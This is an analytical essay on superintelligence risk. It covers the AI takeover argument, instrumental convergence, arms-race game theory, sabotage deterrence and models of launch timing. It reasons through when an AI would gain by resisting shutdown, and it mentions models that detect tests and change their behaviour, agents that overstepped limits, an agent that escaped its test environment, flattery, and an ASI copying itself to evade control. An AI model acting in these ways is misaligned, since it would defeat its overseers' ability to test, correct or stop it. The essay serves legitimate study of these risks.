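| Coup by machine | Better than top experts at weapons design, hacking or strategy, usually with robot soldiers | One person can command a large automated force, or a few executives alone can use a company's best models |
| Elected leader removes limits on power | Reliable at office work, without robots | AI that answers to the leader replaces election officials, and investigations fall mostly on opponents |
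| Gradual loss of influence | AGI that costs less than people in most jobs | Taxes on AI replace taxes on wages, consumers' share of spending falls during a boom, and nobody can follow new laws without AI |
| Change outruns institutions | Able to replace human researchers | Rules are out of date before they take effect, and officials approve AI decisions they have no time to read |
| Hidden persuasion | Today's models | Answers to the same political questions shift after an update, and users' views move away from those of similar non-users |
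| Dependence on AI advice | Today's models | People make worse decisions without AI than they did before they started using it |

An ASI would make most of these outcomes harder to reverse. It could take over the last jobs in which a refusal would matter, and a group with sole control of it might be impossible to remove. It might also be far more persuasive than today's models, though Velez and colleagues' results suggest that getting people's attention would still be difficult.

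Labour's shrinking share of American income would fit a gradual loss of influence, but the trend began too long ago to be much evidence about AI. Governments still rely far less on company taxes than oil states rely on oil. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A more direct test is whether people can still stop something by refusing to do it. If officials resigned over an order and machines carried it out anyway, or if a whole industry went on strike and output didn't fall, those people would already have lost the power that came from being needed.

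## Loss of control over AI, and conflict between states

In an AI takeover, AI systems would act against human wishes and people would be unable to stop them. Conflict between states makes this more likely, because a government that fears a rival's ASI may build its own before anyone knows how to control it. The government may also attack the rival first.

### The takeover argument

The argument has five premises:

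1. People will build an ASI.
2. It will pursue goals persistently and change its plans when something gets in the way.
3. Some of its goals will differ from what people want.
4. Most such goals will give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. People will be unable to stop it.
6. So people will lose control of their future, and may die out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied loss of control over AI for two decades, defends one of the most pessimistic views of the risk. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that if researchers build an ASI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon take aggressive action.

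Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are writing about AI made with something like today's techniques and understanding. El Louadi omits this condition when summarising the book as claiming that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. MIRI thinks safer ways of building AI exist in principle, but doesn't expect anyone to find them soon.

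If extinction requires all five premises and a sixth step from lost control to death, MIRI must be very confident in every step to reach a probability of 90%. Each step must be about 98% likely on average, assuming the ones before it. At 80% each, the total is only 26%. This arithmetic can mislead, since several different failures might lead to the same disaster.

Other estimates are very different. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's speculation that building agents from language models could reduce the risk to about 0.05%, which is 1,800 times lower than 90%. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. This is a fair objection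 to low estimates as well as high ones.

### Whether an ASI would have lasting goals

Premise 1 depends on whether bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion and whether ASI could be reached by other routes. In premise 2, MIRI uses "goal" to mean that the system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, which doesn't require a wish or a feeling. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it adjusts its moves to play for a win whatever its opponent does.

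MIRI argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals. In a complicated world, plans keep failing, so a system that finishes a large project must find new ones and keep trying. Early chatbots didn't seem to have goals, but they couldn't finish large projects either. Recent models can finish much longer tasks, which supports MIRI's view that persistence comes with ability.

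Stockfish also illustrates a weakness in the premise. It does nothing to prevent anyone from unplugging the computer, because its calculations cover only the chessboard. A model that works on a program for a day and then stops also has a narrowly limited goal. Developers could build an ASI that takes on one job at a time. But some of the most valuable jobs, such as running a company or defending a computer network, never end. Customers will pay for systems that do these jobs, so Premise 2 is likely to be true of some systems, even if it isn't true of every possible ASI.

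### Whether its goals would differ from ours

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the **orthogonality thesis**, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from the axes of a graph, since a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly skilled AI could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis contradicts the common expectation that a very intelligent being will also be wise or kind.

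A critic could reply that an AI able to think about anything could also ask whether counting sand is worthwhile. Some philosophers suggest that an ASI would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Bostrom answers that even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational being, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. That seems right, since a brilliant fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

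However, the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which goals training will produce, so premise 3 needs separate support. MIRI's main argument is that developers adjust a modern AI's internal settings until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who love sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might likewise learn a substitute for the intended goal that works in training but fails in new circumstances.

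The comparison is imperfect. Developers constantly test and retrain their models, whereas evolution included no process for examining early humans' motives or correcting them. Developers also start by training models on human writing, which is full of human values. El Louadi adds that chatbots tend to flatter their users, which looks like too much deference, not the pursuit of alien goals. But flattery is also a good example of a substitute goal, because developers wanted helpful answers and training rewarded answers that people liked. Flattery therefore gives some support to premise 3, but almost none to the idea that AI will seek power.

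Testing is also becoming less reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

AI agents overstepped their limits during several tests in 2026. This is evidence for a modest form of premise 3, because it shows that training doesn't yet make AI reliably respect limits while it pursues a task. It also fits premise 2, since the agents persisted when they met obstacles. But it doesn't show that they had lasting goals of their own or wanted power for its own sake. It also doesn't support premise 5, because people found out and could still shut the agents down.

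### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's second idea, the **instrumental convergence thesis**, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. He gives the example of filing a tax return. Nobody has an inner drive to do it, but people with very different ambitions do it because trouble with the tax office would get in their way. Similarly, an AI will usually achieve more of a long-term goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more resources. Someone could therefore predict part of its behaviour without knowing anything about its final goal.

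Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it accepts this, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it tries to disable the switch, the operators catch it with probability $q$ and shut it down for certain, so its chance is

$$0.9\,(1-q)$$

Resisting shutdown is better for the task only if $q$ is below 20%. An AI that its operators would probably catch has a reason to cooperate, but a more capable one with the same goal might not. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore limited evidence of how strong ones will behave. But the calculation assumes that the AI's only goal is to finish the task. If it placed enough value on obeying its operators, it would accept shutdown however small $q$ was.

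Bostrom's thesis has exceptions. An AI might change one of its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* mentions goals that would produce very constrained behaviour, but says systems with such goals would probably not be valuable enough for people to build.

The claim that an ASI with different goals from ours would exterminate people needs more support than the claim that it would come into conflict with them. *The problem* (2025), a later posting of MIRI's text, argues that most goals an ASI might have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might try to produce would be incompatible with human life. An ASI would not need to hate people to destroy them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill lies where engineers want to build a reservoir.

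This reasoning has two gaps. First, "most possible goals" includes endless strange ones that no training process would produce, so counting possible goals doesn't predict which ones an ASI would have. Second, sparing people might require so little of an ASI that even a slight concern for them could be enough to save them. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an ASI that could build anywhere in the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

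MIRI's supporters can answer that an ASI with no concern for people at all would not give up even that much, and that it would start by using the nearest materials, which are on Earth. It might also see people as a threat, since they could switch it off or build a rival. Rendall and colleagues describe how each side might strike first out of fear of the other, even if both would prefer to cooperate. But an ASI strong enough to kill everyone could probably disarm them instead. Differing goals are a much better reason to expect people to lose control than to expect them all to die.

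### Whether people could stop it

Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off an ASI, because one that wanted to keep running could copy itself or persuade someone to help it. They compare people trying to control an ASI to small children trying to control an adult. MIRI adds that engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure with an ASI might leave nobody able to try again.

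The comparison with children leaves out the help people might have. If AI improves gradually, people facing the first dangerous system will have other systems that are nearly as capable, and these could look for signs of deception or find flaws in its plans. This is probably the best reason to doubt premise 5. Such help depends on the other systems being trustworthy, and on people acting on a warning when a shutdown would cost them a lot of money. The other systems would help much less if one system moved far ahead of the rest in a few weeks.

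Bareis and colleagues criticise the research for a different omission, since almost none of the 81 papers discuss the chips, money, institutions and politics that any future AI would depend on. This matters for the takeover argument because an ASI that killed the people who ran its power stations, made its chips and repaired its equipment would soon stop working too. This dependence would protect people only until robots could do those jobs, so it is a reason to expect a takeover to be delayed.

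Their review is less damaging to MIRI's version than to some others. They searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place. They are also right to criticise authors who assume that AI will become conscious, but the takeover argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, just as the chess engine Stockfish doesn't have to be conscious to win.

Amodei takes the risks seriously but calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The premises support his view to the extent that each describes something people can influence, particularly what kinds of systems they build and how much they test them first. A race between states would leave less time to decide what to build and to test it.

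### Why states might race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes ASI as a way to speed up all future military innovation. The first state to have it might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, which now deter others from attacking them. James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even an ASI's attempts. Even if he is right, a government that believes the first ASI will give its owner lasting dominance has a reason to race if it thinks it can win, and to attack if it thinks it will lose.

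*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between racing and careful development. The same reasoning applies to ASI. The winner receives $A$ and the other country receives $B$. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to $x$. If either country races, both suffer an expected harm of $c$ from accidents, misuse or war.

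Suppose that $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 25%. A careful country facing a racer then expects 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20, or 40, minus the harm. The table gives each country's payoff for a small harm and a larger one:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if $c$ = 10 | Payoffs if $c$ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Careful | Races | 30 and 70 | 10 and 50 |
| Races | Careful | 70 and 30 | 50 and 10 |
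| Races | Races | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |

When $c$ is 10, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is 20 in this example. When $c$ is 30, a country does best by copying its rival, so mutual care is stable if each trusts the other. But with these numbers, being careful is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

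Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that ASI presents this second kind of problem, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If ASI brings a decisive military advantage, rivals have strong reasons to go to war over it, and a government that loses control of such a system faces a disaster.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic because he starts with a race already under way. In the table, if the rival races, racing is 20 points better than not racing whether $c$ is 10 or 30, because the country suffers the harm either way. Tan calls this cancellation and concludes that even an enormous shared danger won't stop racers. He doesn't expect smaller disasters to deter them either.

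Tan's conclusion depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose one racer causes a harm of 30 but two cause a harm of 60. Each country then gets 0 if both race, while a country that holds back against a racer still gets 10. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Two hurried projects are plausibly more dangerous than one, since either could fail, so Tan's result is less general than it looks. It is still a good description of leaders who think their rival will race anyway.

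One remedy Tan proposes is for the winner to share its gains. If it gave up enough that $A$ was 70 and $B$ was 50, the left side of the condition would fall from 20 to 5, and mutual care would be stable even with a harm of only 10. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share. Tan also proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause. This might deter them, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

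The model leaves out much that matters, since Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and expect the same benefits and harms. In a version with repeated decisions, cooperation is easier when AGI seems unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful AI development brings large benefits in the meantime. Restraint is therefore harder when countries believe AGI is imminent, which is also when restraint is most important.

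### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They think rivals might prevent a race by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning is:

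1. A state that tries to build an ASI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control.
2. The rivals can disable the project fairly easily.
3. They would rather do so than accept the danger.
4. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

The threats would start with spying and secret sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish an attempt to build ASI from ordinary AI services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to give states time to develop inspections they can trust.

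The plan has attracted several objections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states may miss a rival's advance or mistake normal work for a threat. False alarms could be common. If one project in 100 is an attempt at ASI, and spies detect 90% of such attempts but also suspect 5% of harmless projects, they will raise five or six false alarms for every correct one. A nuclear attack is also much easier to recognise than the moment when an AI project becomes too dangerous.

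The threat may not be credible either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, especially if leaders regard ASI as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that matters could get worse if projects became very resistant to sabotage, because states would then have only missile strikes left to threaten.

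MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for stability. States would probably consider sabotage, and it is better to discuss the limits before a crisis than during one. Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand attacks by AI-equipped rivals, whichever country leads the race. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

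Deterrence works even less well against terrorists, who may have little to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give small groups some of the expertise needed to make biological weapons or attack essential services, and that defenders would often respond too slowly. This danger doesn't depend on ASI. Expertise isn't the only obstacle these groups face, and AI can help defenders too, but a single successful attack could cause enormous harm. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend restricting dangerous abilities, protecting the most capable models from theft and tracking advanced chips.

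### The triple risk of a race, and whether China is in it

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race to build ASI would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI. States have faced the first two in earlier arms races. The third is new, and it means that a country gains nothing by building ASI first if it can't control the system.

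An AI race between states makes loss of control more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research and encourages leaders to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who feared defeat might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

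The risk also grows with the number of developers, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would do so.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race ahead and then use part of its lead to make AI safe. A large lead would allow more time for this than a close race would. But Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China wouldn't attack while it was falling behind and American leaders would slow down once they were ahead. A leader who believed the first ASI would be decisive would find it very hard to pause just before building it.

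They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach ASI first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

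This evidence comes mostly from public behaviour, which a government with a secret project would try to keep reassuring. But satellites can see the largest data centres, so hiding them would be difficult, and the lack of visible signs is some evidence against a secret project. China could also start racing because it believes the United States already is. In the example with a harm of 30, both countries would then drop from 60 points to 30, even if neither had wanted a race.

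Each country would still benefit if its rival's AI were safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research in the same way. A country would not need to wait for an agreement before publishing a method for keeping AI under control, though some methods might also help a rival build more capable systems.

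## Weighing the promise against the risks

Even two governments that trusted each other to slow down would have to decide how long to wait before building an ASI. Researchers could use the time to make it safer, but people it might have saved would die in the meantime. Comparing these effects requires a common unit, and the simplest is the share of people alive today who survive both the wait and the ASI's arrival.

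### Counting only people alive today

Suppose that an ASI launched now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that waiting would cut this to 10%, and that a successful ASI would let people live for a very long time. Suppose also that 1% of the people now alive die each year. On average, 80% of them survive an immediate launch. After a wait of $T$ years, a share of $0.99^T$ is still alive, and on average 90% of those survive the launch. Waiting is therefore better as long as

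$$0.99^T \times 0.90 > 0.80, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T < \frac{\ln(0.80/0.90)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 11.7$$

Waiting five years raises the average share of survivors to 86%, but waiting 12 years cancels the gain, so the best wait is shorter than 12 years. If researchers achieved the full reduction in risk in two years, launching then would be best, and 88% would survive on average.

The limit moves a long way when one assumption changes:

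| Change to the example | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 years |
| 2.5% of people die each year | 4.7 years |
| Better medicine halves deaths during the wait | 23.5 years |
| Other disasters add a 0.5% yearly risk of death | 7.8 years |
| Waiting cuts the risk only from 20% to 19% | 1.2 years |
| Waiting cuts the risk from 50% to 25% | 40 years |
| Waiting cuts the risk from 2% to 1% | 1 year |

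Slow clinical trials after the launch would not affect the choice of launch date, because the same share of people would die during them whenever the launch happened. The most important factor is how much safer waiting would make the launch, since a pause in which nobody learns anything would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

### When Bostrom would launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97.1%. If superintelligence added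 only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. It comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and it depends on valuing a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life slightly above 40 ordinary years, a bet few people would take.

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. In the first of them, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

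where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch, $m_1$ is the rate afterwards, and $r$ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Once the risk is lower than $P^*$, further delay costs more lives than it saves. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 2.5%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $P^*$ is 18.6%, so people who start at 20% should wait only about eight months. His other results include:

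| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The preference for short waits depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom gets an annual rate of 2.5% by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life. That is reasonable over a whole lifetime but much too high for the next few years, because 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With a rate of 1%, $P^*$ falls to 8%, and the wait for an initial risk of 20% grows from eight months to 8.6 years.

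Bostrom calculates that the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, but drops to zero if life after the launch would also be twice as good. He expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls from 20% to about 10.5% within 1.3 years of AGI's arrival, and he would launch then.

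He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. But they would have to pause just when a race makes pausing hardest. If they couldn't, hurrying towards AGI would give up the early safety work and gain nothing.

### What wealth and longer life are worth

Longer life accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's models. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers longer life separately from higher income. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so in this model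 people should not use the AI at all.

As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly, so at some point they should stop even at a 1% annual risk. When they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

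Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. It gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, for different benefits:

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constant | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half that of the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
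| A quarter that of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, if death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, no amount of money can raise well-being above 7. An ASI that made everyone rich but cured nothing would therefore justify surprisingly little risk of extinction. Longer life would justify much more risk because its value doesn't level off in this way.

In this model, people either accept the risk now or never use the AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow pauses. He later found that an error in his code had hidden cases where a pause was best.

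### Future people, consent and second chances

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet, and including them can reverse the answer. In the earlier example, waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. If future people outnumber those alive today by more than eight to one, waiting would be better even if everyone now alive died first, because a ten-point gain in the survival of all those future people outweighs the loss. At the present number of births per year, it would take only about 500 years for eight times today's population to be born.

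That result assumes that waiting brings no other danger of extinction. An extra risk of 0.1% a year, perhaps from engineered diseases, would cancel the gain in about 120 years. So concern for future generations supports waiting for decades much more clearly than waiting for centuries.

Jones finds an exception. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle row of his table. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. This again assumes that people must act now or never. If they could get the same long lives at a lower risk by waiting a century, the delay would take away almost nothing from a very long future.

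Binder (2021) points out in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept more danger than is good for humanity. An ageing ruler or chief executive might sincerely think a gamble is worth taking when most other people would not.

The comparison with surgery also fails here, since a patient consents to an operation, while an ASI would put everyone at risk at once. In the first example, an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly risk of dying benefits from a delay of at most two years, while a healthy 20-year-old could benefit from one of about four decades. Bostrom accepts that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so no date suits everybody. A ban would also affect people without their consent, because someone dying of a disease that an ASI might cure has not agreed to wait. Still, in many moral traditions,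 exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to provide a possible rescue. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

Because people can usually end a pause but cannot reverse extinction, a rule that depends on evidence is better than a fixed date. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. His tests are weak, though, because a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80% chance of passing each one and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. Real tests may be weaker still if the AI can recognise them. Bostrom also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, since whoever is in charge may always find a reason to wait another year.

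The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the probabilities. Published estimates of the risk run from 0.05% to 90%, and there is even less evidence on how much a year of waiting would reduce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that this makes a single number misleading. The calculations can still help locate disagreements, though they can't show whose estimates are right. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 5% and falling slowly should want to launch soon, while someone who thinks it is 50% and falling by a tenth a year should want to wait.

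### Whether the benefits need superintelligence

If narrower AI could deliver most of the benefits, we would lose much less by waiting for ASI. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can do little else, and a program can find suitable patients for a clinical trial without being capable of military strategy. Bostrom finds that treatments for ageing developed without AGI could justify much longer waits. In his scenario with rapid early safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is normally 1.3 years, but it would be 6.3 years if the death rate had already fallen to that of healthy 20-year-olds.

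An ASI would add least where the obstacle is construction, money or politics, as with many remedies for poverty and climate change, and most where nobody yet understands the problem, as with Alzheimer's disease or ageing. Research of this kind needs broad knowledge, so Amodei's virtual biologist could not be very narrow. General models have also outperformed specialised programs at much of the hardest mathematics. But a general model need not far exceed human ability at everything or act without supervision. It could design experiments for a medical laboratory without access to the internet, money or its own code.

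Restricted systems also carry risks. A model that knows enough biology to design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. Companies would have a strong incentive to remove the restrictions, because a system that can act alone is worth more to most customers. Narrower AI is a good reason to be less impatient for ASI, but it won't prevent ASI unless somebody also limits the more powerful systems.

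### Build quickly, set a pace or prohibit

About 62 million people die each year, and people who want to **build quickly** point out that an ASI might prevent many of these deaths. They also doubt that a pause would work. Bostrom warns that research could move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, and that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that superintelligence would lead to a much better world and that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. The case for speed is good if the risk is low or if waiting wouldn't reduce it, but much weaker if even a few months of work on the finished system would make it safer.

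By 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted to control the pace of AI development. In July, 1,224 employees by Mowshowitz's count asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare these tools and were not calling for an immediate slowdown. They turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

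The calls became more urgent in September. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI abilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

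Amodei's November plan is more specific. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies five principles in it: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Amodei also suggests that governments should be able to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

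A 90-day wait would slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than at an ordinary pace. If a generation of models takes six months, the wait makes it nine, which slows progress by a third. If AI has cut the time to one month, the wait makes it four, which slows progress by three-quarters. In the first example, waiting 90 days would mean losing about 0.25% of lives, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk by just 0.2 percentage points. Ninety days may still be too short to find a well-hidden fault, and the rule works only if every leading developer follows it.

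On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on ability instead of speed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers should show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

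That goes further than most proposals from AI companies, because it treats a very capable system as dangerous even if its goals are right. But OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pretraining loss, the measure it suggests, also leaves out much of what makes models capable. After an agent escaped its test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, so a single company can stop for a while, though OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

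Others want to **prohibit superintelligence for now**. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the technology will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, but no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of October, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The statement leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree.

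MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows what enforcement might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, monitor large groups of chips and restrict research that could help developers get around the limit. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part, but without them the limit on computing power would soon become ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit four years from now would achieve as much as one 81 times as large today.

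A treaty makes the most sense to people who think the risk is very high and that safety research needs decades. Its main weakness is that it must work almost everywhere. Bostrom fears that weak enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states, and that strong enforcement could create a dangerous system of control.

People who see AI as **normal technology** prefer to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor favour stronger defences, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such attempts would leave society dependent on those few never failing. A hospital with secure computers and a plan for working without them is safer whether an attack comes from a criminal, a government or an AI. These measures are worth taking under any of the other policies, and they don't require agreement about superintelligence. They offer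 the least protection against a first failure from which nobody could recover, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely.

### Regulatory capture and the antitrust complaint

People may suspect that companies asking for regulation want to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the use of government rules to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same possibility. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, instead read the appeals as a sincere admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

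The charge of regulatory capture fits some rules better than others. A $20 million audit costs 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Requiring audits of every company would therefore protect the largest ones. A 90-day wait that applies only to the most capable models would instead hurt the leading companies, since one with a four-month lead could lose most of it. Legislators can reduce the danger of capture by applying the strictest rules only to the most powerful systems.

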